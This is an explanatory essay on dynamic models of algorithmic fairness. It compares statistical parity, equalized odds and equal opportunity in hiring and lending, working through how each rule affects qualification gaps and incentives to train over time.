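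Raab and Liu consider the complete separation of the groups their weakest assumption. They suspect, but don't prove, that even fairly weak copying between groups would close the gap under a single cut-off. Most applicants for the same jobs have some contact with people in other groups, so the model fits isolated communities better than it fits, for example, men and women in the same city.

### When parity restores equality and when it breaks it

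Mouzannar and colleagues model a more general spillover, in which a person's chance of staying or becoming qualified depends on what share of the group the employer accepts, counting qualified and unqualified people separately. They leave the form of this dependence almost entirely open, so the model covers groups that respond well or badly to more offers.

The employer in the model can tell exactly who is qualified and has no limit on the number of jobs. When unconstrained, it accepts every qualified applicant and no one else, which satisfies equalized odds. The paper's comparison of the unconstrained rule with parity therefore also compares equalized odds with parity, for an employer that makes no mistakes.

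Such an employer can reach parity in two ways. With 58 qualified applicants in group A and 2 in group B, it could hire both qualified applicants from group B and only 2 of the 58 from group A, which Mouzannar and colleagues call under-acceptance. Or it could hire all 58 from group A and 58 from group B, including 56 who are unqualified, which they call over-acceptance. When the groups are the same size, over-acceptance is more profitable if a good hire earns more than a bad one costs, and under-acceptance is more profitable if the reverse is true.

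In some cases the groups would become equal even under the unconstrained rule. Under-acceptance then also leads to equality, but the employer earns no more in any round and may earn less. Over-acceptance can prevent equality, leaving group B permanently below the rate it would otherwise have reached. If over-acceptance leads to equality fast enough, the employer can earn more over time than it would have without parity, because it gets more qualified applicants sooner.

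Parity can do more to close the gap when there are several equilibria and the unconstrained rule leaves the groups at different ones. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance then closes the gap, provided that qualified people are at least as likely to be qualified in the next round as unqualified people are, and that group B doesn't start exactly on a tipping point. The gap closes because group A falls. Group B is treated as it would be under the unconstrained rule and ends up at the same level, while group A loses offers until it drops to that level. If group B was heading for 17 percent and group A for 44, both finish at 17.

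Over-acceptance, by contrast, leaves group A's treatment unchanged, so the groups can become equal only if group B rises to group A's level. In the model, this may not happen, because hiring many unqualified people from group B could lead either more or fewer of the group to qualify.

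## When groups respond differently to acceptance and rejection

Even without spillovers, a gap can last under equalized odds if the same decision affects the two groups differently. Suppose group A keeps the earlier transition probabilities. Qualified people stay qualified with probability 0.9 if they get an offer and 0.6 if they don't, and unqualified people become qualified with probability 0.4 with an offer and 0.2 without one. Group B is the same except that an unqualified person without an offer has only a 0.05 chance of becoming qualified, perhaps because fewer people in the group can afford another course. This chance stays at 0.05 here, whereas in the tipping-point example it rose to 0.2 once enough of group B was qualified.

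With a true positive rate of 50 percent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, the groups again settle at 44 and 17 percent qualified. This time they do so whatever their starting levels, so even two groups that begin equally qualified would end up with this gap.

If 58 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B start out qualified, equalized odds gives 29 of the 30 jobs to group A. After one round, 51.9 percent of group A and 6.4 percent of group B are qualified, a gap of 45.5 points. About 31 points remain from the original gap. The other 15 or so are new and arise because group B's unqualified members have a lower chance of becoming qualified after a rejection.

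Under parity, each group gets 15 offers. If the employer hires group B's 2 qualified applicants first, the other 13 offers go to unqualified people, whose chance of qualifying rises from 0.05 to 0.4. Group B's qualification rate reaches 11.3 percent and group A's falls to 47.7 percent. Parity keeps the gap smaller in later rounds too, but doesn't close it. With 60 jobs per round, the groups settle at 48 and 31 percent under parity, compared with 54 and 23 percent under equalized odds. In the tipping-point example, 60 jobs were enough for parity to close the gap.

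How much parity helps group B depends on which of its chances is lower. The table shows the share of group B qualified after one round, when the groups again start at 58 and 2 percent and there are 30 jobs. Group A ends the round at 51.9 percent under equalized odds and 47.7 percent under parity in every row.

| What differs in group B | B after equalized odds | B after parity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.1% | 24.0% |
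| Unqualified, no offer: 0.05 instead of 0.2 | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| Qualified, no offer: 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| Unqualified, with an offer: 0.1 instead of 0.4 | 21.1% | 20.1% |

Parity helps most in the second row, where rejection does the most harm to unqualified people and group B has 98 of them. In the last row, being hired leaves unqualified members of group B worse off than being rejected. For example, they might fail quickly and then find it harder to get training. Parity then leaves both groups less qualified than equalized odds does, but the gap between them is smaller, 27.6 points instead of 30.8, because group A loses more than group B.

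### An employer that has to guess who is qualified

The employer in these examples never hires an unqualified person by mistake. Zhang and colleagues model an employer that can make mistakes, and let the transitions and the employer's information differ between groups. The earlier model by Mouzannar and colleagues had neither feature.

Qualified people tend to score higher than unqualified people. The pattern of scores can differ between groups but doesn't change over time. In every round, the employer chooses the rule with the highest expected return for that round, without considering how its decisions will affect later applicants. Each person then becomes qualified or unqualified for the next round according to their group's transition probabilities, and gets a new score.

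The employer works out an applicant's chance of being qualified from two things, the score and the group's qualification rate:

odds of being qualified = α / (1 − α) × (how common the score is among qualified people / how common it is among unqualified people)

Suppose an employer gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one, so it hires anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified. If 58 percent of group A is qualified, an applicant from group A can get an offer even with a score that is slightly more common among unqualified people than qualified ones. If 2 percent of group B is qualified, an applicant from group B needs a score at least 49 times as common among qualified people as among unqualified people. An unconstrained employer therefore sets a much higher cut-off for group B, even if the test works equally well in both groups.

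Zhang and colleagues prove that cut-offs are also the most profitable way to satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity, as long as a higher score is always better evidence of qualification. Under statistical parity, the employer sets the two cut-offs so that the last people hired have, on average across the groups, a break-even chance of being qualified. If the groups are the same size and the break-even chance is 50 percent, the last person hired from group A might have a 70 percent chance of being qualified and the last person hired from group B a 30 percent chance.

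Cut-offs fall when more people are qualified, and the new cut-offs affect who qualifies next. The paper proves that this process has at least one equilibrium if the cut-offs change continuously with the qualification rates and no transition probability is exactly 0 or 1. One condition that guarantees a single equilibrium is that offers and rejections have similar enough effects on people. The paper's comparisons between hiring rules all assume a single equilibrium, so they don't cover tipping points.

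### When an offer helps and when it discourages

An offer might give someone access to training and experience, or it might remove a reason to keep studying. Zhang and colleagues call the first a "leg-up" effect and the second a "lack of motivation" effect. In their leg-up regime, an offer raises the chance of being qualified next time or leaves it unchanged, for both qualified and unqualified people. In their loss-of-motivation regime, an offer lowers that chance or leaves it unchanged for both.

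If people lose motivation after an offer, the critics' argument reverses. An example uses the usual four probabilities for both groups but swaps the effects of acceptance and rejection. A qualified person has a 0.6 chance of staying qualified after an offer and 0.9 after a rejection, and an unqualified person has a 0.2 chance of qualifying after an offer and 0.4 after a rejection. If 58 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B start out qualified and there are 30 jobs, equalized odds leads to 60.3 and 40.7 percent after one round, a gap of 19.6 points. Parity leads to 64.5 and 37.8 percent, a gap of 26.7 points. The gap is larger under parity because group B gets more of the jobs, and in this example an offer lowers a person's chance of being qualified in the next round.

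Loss of motivation seems unlikely in most jobs, since people usually get better at work by doing it. It might occur when a rejected applicant goes back to college while a successful one takes a job that teaches little. It differs from the incentive to train before applying, which depends on the offers people expect, because it is a response to a decision they have already received.

Evidence on the leg-up effect is indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending, including a study from Burkina Faso, in which training and good leadership among borrowers could improve repayment. This suggests that help given alongside a loan can work, but it doesn't show that the loan itself makes borrowers more reliable.

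In the two mixed cases, an offer either helps unqualified people learn while qualified people grow complacent, or helps qualified people advance while unqualified people fail and fall back. The second case worries many opponents of parity. Zhang and colleagues found that the rules can't be compared in general in either case, because small changes in the scores or transitions can reverse the result, so their theorems don't settle the dispute about unqualified hires who fail.

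A population may never settle at an equilibrium, even when there is only one. In the loss-of-motivation regime, a high qualification rate leads the employer to lower its cut-off, and the extra offers reduce people's motivation. The qualification rate then falls, and the employer raises its cut-off again. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cycles in simulations using data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Under the most profitable cut-off, qualification rates kept oscillating in 29 percent of the loss-of-motivation cases and in none of the leg-up cases.

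### When fairness conditions narrow the gap

Zhang and colleagues compare the unconstrained rule with parity and equal opportunity, but not with full equalized odds. However, if qualified people's scores are distributed the same way in both groups, and unqualified people's scores are too, equal opportunity leads the employer to use one cut-off for everyone. The groups then have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, which satisfies equalized odds.

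#### The same scores but different transitions

In this case, as in the opening example, Zhang and colleagues' results on equal opportunity also apply to equalized odds. Their Theorem 4 covers groups with the same patterns of scores but different transitions. Compared with the unconstrained rule, parity and equal opportunity each leave a gap that is no larger in the leg-up regime and at least as large in the loss-of-motivation regime. The group that would be behind under the unconstrained rule never overtakes the other.

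Both conditions lower group B's cut-off and raise group A's, compared with the unconstrained rule, so more people in group B get offers and fewer in group A do. This narrows the qualification gap between the groups if offers help people qualify, and widens it if offers discourage them.

The paper's appendix lists the equilibrium gaps in 18 simulated cases of this kind, 9 in each regime. These are four of them, in percentage points:

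| Regime | Unconstrained rule | Equalized odds | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 61.3 | 48.7 | 36.1 |
| Leg-up | 58.8 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Loss of motivation | 16.9 | 19.1 | 23.1 |
| Loss of motivation | 26.6 | 29.2 | 33.2 |

Parity changed the gap more than equalized odds did in all 18 cases, narrowing it in the leg-up regime and widening it in the other. These simulations support the critics' view that equalized odds leaves a larger gap than parity when offers help people qualify. But equalized odds still narrowed the gap in all nine leg-up cases, so the simulations don't support the view that it is worse than having no fairness condition. The hiring rule may also have little effect. In the second row, even parity removed only about 3 of the 59 points, and the rest came from the difference in transitions.

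#### The same transitions but different scores

Theorem 5 covers the leg-up regime when both groups have the same transitions. Qualified people have the same pattern of scores in both groups, but unqualified people in group B tend to score lower than those in group A. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a test biased against group B, although only the scores of unqualified people differ. The employer mistakenly hires unqualified people from group B less often, so they are less likely to gain the experience that being hired would give them.

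The theorem also requires b, what a good hire earns, to be large enough compared with c, what a bad one costs. There is one score that is equally common among the unqualified members of both groups. If r is how common that score is among unqualified people divided by how common it is among qualified people, the condition is:

b / c ≥ r × (1 − T10) / T00

With T10 = 0.6 and T00 = 0.2, and a score equally common among qualified and unqualified people, a good hire must earn at least twice what a bad one costs. Group B then ends up behind under the unconstrained rule. Equal opportunity narrows the gap but never puts group B ahead. Parity either narrows the gap or puts group B ahead.

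Parity reversed the gap in five of the nine cases that Zhang and colleagues simulated, but it put group B ahead by at most 0.06 percentage points. In the case with the largest gap, group B was about 26 points behind under the unconstrained rule, 17 under equal opportunity and 0.2 under parity.

Full equalized odds would do better than equal opportunity here. Both groups have the same transitions, so if their true and false positive rates also matched, the gap would eventually close, as it did in the basic model. Equal opportunity leaves a gap because it lets the employer accept unqualified people from group A at a higher rate than those from group B. To remove that difference, the employer might have to choose some applicants by lottery.

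#### Groups that would have become equal anyway

Theorem 3 concerns groups that reach the same qualification rate under the unconstrained rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any patterns of scores and any target rate between 0 and 1, some set of transitions leads both groups to that rate. Imposing either parity or equal opportunity then makes the groups unequal if their patterns of scores differ, but keeps them equal if the patterns are the same.

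The harm comes from moving cut-offs that were already producing equality. To meet the fairness condition, the employer raises one group's cut-off and lowers the other's, which changes the mix of offers that had kept the groups level. Zhang and colleagues note that such equality needs quite specific transitions and that inequality is more common. The result is therefore a reason to check whether a gap is already closing before changing the hiring rule, but it gives only weak support for expecting harm where a large gap has lasted for decades.

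If acceptance and rejection affect later qualifications in the same way in both groups, equalized odds keeps equally qualified groups equal, even when their score distributions differ. This is because it requires the same acceptance rates across groups for qualified applicants and for unqualified applicants. If the groups respond differently, equalized odds does not guarantee that they stay equal. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) also finds that, in its model, groups that respond in the same way end up equally qualified even when the institution faces no penalty for discrimination.

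### The credit-score simulation

The credit-score simulation started with a population that was 12 percent black and 88 percent white, in which 34 percent of black borrowers and 76 percent of white borrowers repaid. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to each group's scores, calculated the lender's best cut-offs under each rule, updated the repayment rates and repeated the process until the rates settled. They had to invent the transitions because they had no data on the same people over time.

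All the transitions followed the leg-up pattern. In one set, black and white borrowers had the same transition probabilities. An unqualified person without a loan had a 0.1 chance of being qualified next time, and a qualified person with a loan had a 0.9 chance. The researchers varied the chances for unqualified people with a loan and qualified people without one from 0.1 to 0.9.

Parity was the more reliable rule in these runs. Equal opportunity sometimes made the groups less equal, and this effect grew as the prospects of unqualified borrowers who got loans improved. Equal opportunity could make the groups equal when qualified people usually stayed qualified after a rejection.

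Critics of equalized odds should be careful about citing the bad cases, because the lending example used equal opportunity, which equalizes only true positive rates. Black and white borrowers had different patterns of scores, so false positive rates still differed, and unqualified borrowers in one group could get loans at a higher rate than those in the other. With both groups responding to acceptance and rejection in the same way, full equalized odds would have closed the qualification gap in the long run.

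That defense fails in the simulations where black borrowers had worse transitions. An unqualified black borrower without a loan had a 0.1 chance of being qualified next time, compared with 0.4 for a white borrower. Inequality increased in these simulations, which are closer to the opening example, where equal treatment leaves a permanent gap.

*Simulating Eutopia* reports another way equal opportunity can stop helping. Its simulated lender satisfied equal opportunity early and then behaved much like one that only maximized profit, leaving between 15 and 26 percent of each group without a loan throughout. A lender trained to equalize outcomes lent to nearly everyone and closed the wealth gap while earning two-thirds of the maximum profit. Again, the comparison didn't include full equalized odds.

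### Changing the cut-offs

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an employer could keep its fairness condition but deliberately choose cut-offs that earn it less in the current round. Both groups' qualification rates rise in the long run if the employer lowers the cut-offs for both groups in the leg-up regime, or raises them for both in the loss-of-motivation regime.

The paper proves that, in a leg-up case where both groups have the same patterns of scores, slightly lowering the cut-offs can raise the employer's long-run average return under equal opportunity. That rule also satisfies equalized odds. An employer can therefore lose money on marginal hires at first and earn it back later from a better pool of applicants.

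Raising both groups' qualification rates doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them. In the opening example, suppose the employer raises the TPR from 50 to 80 percent in both groups while still hiring no unqualified people. Group A settles at 56 percent qualified and group B at 24 percent, so the gap grows from 28 points to 32. If the lower cut-off also lets in a tenth of unqualified applicants, the groups settle at 58 and 35 percent, and the gap shrinks to 23 points. Offers to unqualified applicants help group B more because its unqualified members lose more from a rejection. But hiring them as well brings the total to about 85 jobs per round, compared with 31 in the opening example, so an employer with a fixed number of vacancies couldn't adopt this policy.

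An employer that doesn't have to meet a fairness condition in every round has more choice of cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues give a test for whether separate cut-offs could bring two groups to the same qualification rate, in either the leg-up or the loss-of-motivation regime. In the leg-up regime, a group's rate is lowest if the employer rejects everyone and highest if it accepts everyone. Some pair of cut-offs can bring both groups to any rate that lies within both of their ranges, but if the ranges don't overlap, no cut-offs can make the rates equal.

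In the opening example, group A can settle anywhere between 33 and 80 percent and group B anywhere between 11 and 80 percent, so equality is possible. To keep both at 44 percent, the employer would have to make about 22 offers in group A and 49 in group B. This goes well beyond parity, because group B would get more than twice as many offers.

The employer could also make these groups equal in a much less attractive way, by hiring nobody from group A and every qualified applicant from group B. Both groups would then settle at 33 percent. A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues similarly complained that the result doesn't show what is given up for equality, and that employers can often reach it by making everyone worse off. Another reviewer pointed out that the law may forbid separate cut-offs in many of the settings the paper discusses.

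In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) propose a method in which a policymaker chooses a fair long-run state, such as equal credit scores in both groups, and a computer searches for one fixed rule that leads there from any starting point. The method allows the groups to respond differently to decisions, but it requires good estimates of those responses and assumes that the responses stay the same while the population changes.

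### Changing what happens after the decision

Zhang and colleagues' other proposed remedy is to improve the transitions themselves, for instance by supporting people after an acceptance or a rejection. They prove that raising any one of a group's four probabilities always raises that group's equilibrium qualification rate.

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, point out that this doesn't show whether support narrows the gap. In the opening example, support can narrow or widen it. If a program adds 0.1 in both groups to the chance that an unqualified person without an offer becomes qualified, the gap falls from 28 points to 17. If another program adds 0.1 to the chance that a qualified person without an offer stays qualified, the gap rises to 30 points, because group A has more qualified people to benefit. Raising only group B's lower chance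 from 0.05 to 0.2 would eventually close the gap without changing the hiring rule.

Zhang and Hosoi's own model is about loans. People who repay on time become more likely to repay in future, people who pay late become less likely to, and people who don't get a loan stay as they were. If the advantaged group is better placed at every level of risk, no cut-off applied to everyone can reduce the gap in the next round, unless some people reach the top or bottom of the scale. The only cut-offs that equalize progress do so by holding the advantaged group back without helping the other group.

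They compared changing the cut-offs with reducing the penalty for late payment, either for everyone or only for the disadvantaged group. In many of their simulations, a policymaker who cared mainly about raising overall outcomes did best by reducing the penalty only for the disadvantaged group, while one who cared mainly about equality did best by changing the cut-offs. Changing the cut-offs can create equality by lowering the advantaged group's results, which helps explain this pattern. In hiring, the equivalent of a smaller late-payment penalty would be making a failed first job less damaging, through retraining or a trial period that doesn't count against the worker.

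### How little employers know about the people they reject

Choosing between these remedies depends on the transition probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues admit are extremely hard to measure. They also warn that small changes in these probabilities can reverse some of their conclusions. An employer might see whether a new hire improves, but two of the four probabilities describe people it rejected. One reviewer raised this problem about the proposed support programs.

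Data on hires alone can be badly misleading. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that an employer could hire equally qualified people from two groups while a large gap in qualification remained among all applicants. An equal opportunity check that used only hires would always show perfect equality, because every qualified person in the data was hired.

Predicting the missing outcomes helps only if the predictions are accurate. Suppose an employer rejects 90 percent of group B and predicts that 15 percent of those people are qualified, when only 5 percent are. It then overestimates group B's qualification rate by 9 percentage points. If its figures for group A are correct, the gap appears 9 points smaller than it is, and the employer may think its hiring rule is working.

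The employer's own results aren't a safe substitute either. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when a decision-maker measures its losses by the accuracy of its decisions, they can fall because applicants have become less qualified. An employer may make fewer mistakes each year only because more of its applicants are easy to reject.

The reviewers of Zhang and colleagues' paper had other doubts about its realism. In the model, the employer knows exactly how scores relate to qualification, but real employers have to estimate this. The model also assumes that people respond only to the latest decision about them. In reality, a lender or employer may consider someone's whole history, and there may be spillovers, with people reacting to how their group as a whole is treated.

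Two reviewers also objected to the original COMPAS simulation, which assumed that prison makes people less likely to reoffend, and cited research suggesting the opposite. The published version covers all four combinations of helpful and harmful effects. This makes the simulation more useful for showing what could happen, but it gives no evidence about which combination is true, and the same uncertainty applies to hiring.

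## Why statistical parity can weaken the incentive to qualify

In the models discussed so far, people become more or less qualified after an employer accepts or rejects them. But people also train before they apply, because they hope it will get them a better job. Training takes time and money, so they have little reason to do it if they would probably get the job anyway, or if they would be very unlikely to get it even with training. Statistical parity can discourage training by making offers too easy to get without it.

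Coate and Loury built the standard model of this problem in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). They wanted to know whether affirmative action, by which they meant statistical parity in access to good jobs, could end discrimination and then become unnecessary, or would have to continue forever.

### What someone gains by qualifying

In the model, the cost of training varies from person to person but is distributed the same way in both groups. Each person decides whether to train, and those who train become qualified. Everyone then takes a test, and the employer sets a cut-off score for each group. Everyone wants the job, which pays qualified and unqualified hires the same.

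Write v for what the job is worth to a worker, compared with the next best job, and k for what it would cost a particular person to qualify. A person who qualifies gets the job with a probability equal to the TPR, and so can expect TPR × v − k. A person who doesn't qualify can expect FPR × v. Qualifying is therefore worthwhile if:

k ≤ v × (TPR − FPR)

The right-hand side is the incentive to qualify. A group's qualification rate, α, is the share of its members whose cost is no higher than this amount.

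Suppose the test is marked out of 100 and the cut-off is a fraction s of full marks. Suppose also that the true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − s² and the false positive rate (FPR) is (1 − s)². The table shows how the cut-off affects the incentive to qualify.

| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 10 | 99% | 81% | 18 points |
| 30 | 91% | 49% | 42 points |
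| 50 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 70 | 51% | 9% | 42 points |
| 90 | 19% | 1% | 18 points |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

With a cut-off of 10, almost everyone who trains gets the job, but so do 81 percent of those who don't. With a cut-off of 90, hardly anyone gets the job without training, but those who train have only a 19 percent chance of getting it. Training raises the chance of being hired by the same amount in both cases, so the incentive to train is the same. The incentive is highest with a cut-off of 50, the score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified people. Coate and Loury show that the incentive has a single peak like this whenever higher scores are better evidence of qualification.

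### How a low opinion of a group confirms itself

If an employer gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one, its best cut-off on this test is 100 minus the percentage of the group it expects to be qualified. It sets the cut-off at 40 if it believes 60 percent of the group is qualified, and at 80 if it believes 20 percent is.

Suppose the job is worth $100,000 more over a career than the alternative. In each group, qualifying would cost 20 percent of people $20,000, another 40 percent $40,000, and the remaining 40 percent $60,000. The employer believes that 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B are qualified.

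| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's belief about α | 60% | 20% |
| Cut-off | 40 | 80 |
| TPR | 84% | 36% |
| FPR | 36% | 4% |
| Incentive to qualify | $48,000 | $32,000 |
| Share who qualify | 60% | 20% |

The employer's beliefs about both groups are correct, even though the groups have the same training costs and the employer isn't prejudiced against either. People in group A who could qualify for $40,000 do so, but those in group B with the same costs don't, because the high cut-off makes training not worth the cost. Even if the employer believed that 25 percent of group B was qualified and lowered the cut-off to 75, the incentive would rise only to $37,500 and the share who qualify would stay at 20 percent. The employer would have to believe that about 28 percent was qualified before people with $40,000 costs started to train.

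Group B and the employers would both be better off if 60 percent of the group qualified. But one employer can't bring this about alone, because workers don't know which employer they will meet, so they decide whether to train based on how employers in general behave. In the extreme case, employers believe that nobody in a group is qualified and hire none of its members, so nobody in the group trains.

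In Coate and Loury's model, a group can escape this situation if it gets the resources to invest in skills. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) is too pessimistic on this point, as it describes a poverty trap that persists even with those resources because employers still expect the group's members to be less productive. In the example above, a $10,000 training grant for everyone in group B would reduce the $40,000 cost to $30,000, which is less than the $32,000 incentive. Sixty percent of the group would then qualify, employers would lower the cut-off, and the improvement would last after the grants ended. Coate and Loury note that direct training subsidies would easily solve the problem, but they assume that the government can't tell who has really trained.

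### How parity can make the gap wider

In Coate and Loury's example, only qualified people pass the test and only unqualified people fail it. The rest, 30 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people, get an unclear result. A good hire earns the employer two-thirds of what a bad one costs, so the employer wants at least a 60 percent chance that an applicant is qualified. An applicant with an unclear result meets this standard only if at least half of the applicant's group is qualified.

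Suppose training costs are spread evenly between zero and $100,000 and the job is worth $70,000. Without parity, the employer can end up accepting unclear results from group A but not from group B. The incentive to qualify is then $56,000 in group A and $49,000 in group B, so 56 and 49 percent qualify. Because the first rate is above 50 percent and the second is below it, the employer has reason to keep treating the groups differently. About 65 percent of group A gets the job, compared with 34 percent of group B.

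Parity requires the employer to close this gap in offers. Accepting everyone in group B with an unclear result doesn't quite close it, so the employer must also either accept some members of group B who failed the test or reject some members of group A with unclear results.

If group A makes up 95 percent of the workforce, the employer would have to turn down 19 people from group A to avoid hiring one person from group B who failed. About two-thirds of those 19 would be qualified, so the employer would lose more by rejecting them than by hiring the one person from group B. The employer leaves group A's treatment unchanged and hires some of the people in group B who failed.

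This makes training less worthwhile in group B. Fewer people train, so more fail, and to keep the selection rates equal the employer has to accept a larger share of those who fail. Group B's qualification rate falls from 49 percent to 48 after one round, 46 after five rounds and eventually 44.

| | Group A, with or without parity | Group B without parity | Group B with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 100% | 70% | 100% |
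| FPR | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Incentive to qualify | $56,000 | $49,000 | $44,000 |
| Qualification rate | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Selection rate | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Parity has widened the qualification gap from 7 points to 12. In this patronizing equilibrium, the employer correctly believes that group B is less qualified and makes it easier for the group's unqualified members to get the job, which gives them less reason to qualify. Parity also has an equilibrium in which 56 percent of each group qualifies, but it is unstable. If group B started at 55 percent, its rate would gradually fall to 44 percent.

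The preference also has to be permanent. If the government withdrew the rule, fewer than half of group B's members would be qualified, so the employer would go back to rejecting those with unclear results. The same can happen when parity narrows the gap. If the job is worth only $65,000 and group A makes up 98 percent of the workforce, parity raises group B's qualification rate from 45.5 to 48 percent, against 52 percent in group A. Because the employer accepts unclear results only from a group in which at least half are qualified, ending parity would return group B to 45.5 percent.

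Members of group B nevertheless gain from parity in this model. They get nearly twice as many offers at the same pay, and fewer of them spend money on training. Parity is a poor way to close the qualification gap here, but a critic who cares mainly about who has the good jobs might still prefer it.

Coate and Loury prove that a patronizing equilibrium can also arise when the test gives ordinary scores instead of only three possible results, if group B is a small enough part of the workforce and lowering the cut-off discourages enough people from training. Zhu (2023) argues in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* that parity pushes the employer past the point where both groups have the same incentive to qualify, whereas requiring equal true positive rates would stop the employer at that point.

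#### When one group has higher training costs

Parity can also widen a gap that begins with unequal schooling. Suppose qualifying is harder for group B, and 70 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B are qualified. The employer's cut-offs on the 100-mark test are 30 for group A and 40 for group B. A mild version of parity might move them to 32 and 35, so that group B gets a larger share of the jobs. The difference between TPR and FPR then falls from 48 points to 45.5 in group B and rises from 42 to about 43.5 in group A. As a result, fewer people train in group B, which was already behind, and more train in group A.

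If fewer people were qualified in both groups, the same policy would strengthen group B's incentive to qualify. With 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B qualified, the cut-offs would be 60 and 70. Lowering group B's to 65 would raise its difference from 42 points to 45.5, because training has its greatest effect at a cut-off below 70. The direction of the policy's effect therefore depends on whether the job is already fairly easy to get or out of reach for most people.

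### When parity leads to equality

In the three-result example, parity closes the gap if the groups are the same size. The employer then has to turn down only one person from group A, instead of 19, to avoid hiring one person from group B who failed. It accepts everyone from group B with an unclear result and rejects a few of those from group A. After one round, 56 percent of group B and 54.5 percent of group A are qualified, and both groups soon settle at 56 percent. The government could then withdraw the rule and hiring would not change. With these numbers, parity stops being harmful once group B makes up about 9 percent of the workforce.

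Coate and Loury also give a condition that guarantees equality whatever the size of the groups. Lowering a cut-off lets more people through, but it may also discourage training, so that fewer people score well. The condition is that the first effect is always larger than the second, so a lower cut-off always means a higher selection rate. Two groups with the same selection rate must then have the same cut-off, and therefore the same incentive to qualify. Since their training costs are the same, they end up equally qualified.

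This is likely when people who trained score much like people who didn't, or when training would not be worth the cost for the average person even at the cut-off that rewards it most. If training costs are spread evenly upward from zero, it is enough for the lowest score to be less than twice as common among unqualified people as among qualified people. If costs follow an exponential distribution, in which low costs are the most common, the limit is about 8.4 times. The three-result test exceeds both limits because qualified people never fail it. A highly accurate test also makes parity more likely to leave group B less qualified than before.

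Parity can make the groups equal without raising group B's qualification rate. Coate and Loury warn that it could instead lower employers' opinion of group A and leave both groups worse off.

#### Paying workers or paying employers

Coate and Loury generally prefer to pay members of group B a bonus for getting the good job, which raises v and so makes training more attractive at any cut-off. In the three-result example, a bonus of only $1,500 would raise group B's incentive from $49,000 to just over $50,000. Slightly more than half the group would then qualify, the employer would start accepting unclear results, and the gap would stay closed after the bonus ended. This small bonus works because group B starts just below the 50 percent line. A larger gap could require a much larger bonus.

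Paying employers to hire from group B is riskier because a large payment makes them lower the cut-off for that group, which can discourage training in the same way as statistical parity.

Parity seems to be the only policy that can help when employers hire nobody from group B. A bonus for getting the job is useless because nobody in the group expects to get it. A small payment to employers doesn't persuade them to hire people they believe are unqualified, and a large one makes them want to hire everyone, which removes the reason to train. Parity at least requires employers to start hiring from the group.

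Fryer and Loury (2013) reach a different conclusion in *Valuing Diversity*. In their model, if a policy can treat groups differently, the efficient way to help a disadvantaged group is to give it preferred access to jobs or college places, with no direct help to acquire skills. People buy these places and keep the value of what they produce in them, so they gain from skill even if they are certain to get a place. Easier access then gives them more reason to train. In Coate and Loury's model, an unqualified hire earns as much as a qualified one, so their warning applies best to jobs with fixed pay and little risk of dismissal.

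### What changes under other assumptions

In their survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) criticize Coate and Loury for holding pay fixed, since parity changes how profitable it is to hire from each group. Moro and Norman (1999), in *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, let employers compete for workers, so pay depends on how likely someone with a given score is to be qualified. They find that inequality can persist under parity, but the direct effects are nearly the reverse of those in the earlier model. Parity gives group B more reason to train but also tends to lower the group's pay, so group B ends up worse off unless enough people respond by training. In this simplified economy, requiring equal average pay in each type of job as well as equal selection rates would make the groups equal.

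Preferences can do more harm when they apply to jobs that don't require skill. Fang and Moro describe a model by Fang and Norman in which well-paid public jobs go to skilled and unskilled applicants at the same rate. For these jobs TPR − FPR is zero, so better access to them reduces the incentive to train for private jobs. The group with no access to public jobs can then earn more on average than the group with access. This requires that public jobs pay only moderately more than private ones and that private employers use a fairly inaccurate test.

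Coate and Loury also assume that nobody learns at work. If people do, the extra unqualified workers hired under parity may eventually become an advantage. In the three-result example, unqualified hires make up about 9 percent of group A, and their share of group B is zero without parity and about 21 percent with it. If half of them learned to do the job well, while everyone's training and hiring decisions stayed the same, the gap in ability would be 11.4 points without parity and 6 points with it. The gap is smaller with parity once more than about a quarter of unqualified hires learn the job. The patronizing equilibrium is therefore a stronger objection to parity in occupations that demand years of training beforehand than in those people mostly learn by doing.

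The model also leaves out spillovers. A common argument for parity is that successful members of a group become role models who encourage others to train. Fang and Moro report that Chung's model gives this argument little support if role models matter only for the information they provide. Once people know that employers must hire more of their group, they already expect better prospects, so they learn nothing new from seeing a particular person get a job. More contact between the groups may be more effective, because in Bowles and colleagues' model of social networks it can make unequal outcomes unstable.

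When an employer has a fixed number of jobs, applicants also have an incentive to outdo each other, not just to meet a cut-off. Cotton, Hickman and Price, in *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, find that people's incentive to invest in skills depends heavily on how strong their competitors are. If parity reserves 15 of 30 jobs for group B, its members compete only with each other. Those who had no realistic chance against group A may now find training worthwhile, while those who would have got a job anyway may make less effort.

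Fang and Moro also describe another way to avoid the patronizing equilibrium, which Chung proposed. Members of group B can buy unemployment insurance when they decide whether to train. The insurance is worth buying only if they think employers are very unlikely to hire them. If enough people buy it, the government subsidizes employment for the whole group. Because the subsidy begins only when workers expect employers to be too reluctant to hire them, it can end the bad equilibrium without creating a new one in which offers are too easy to get.

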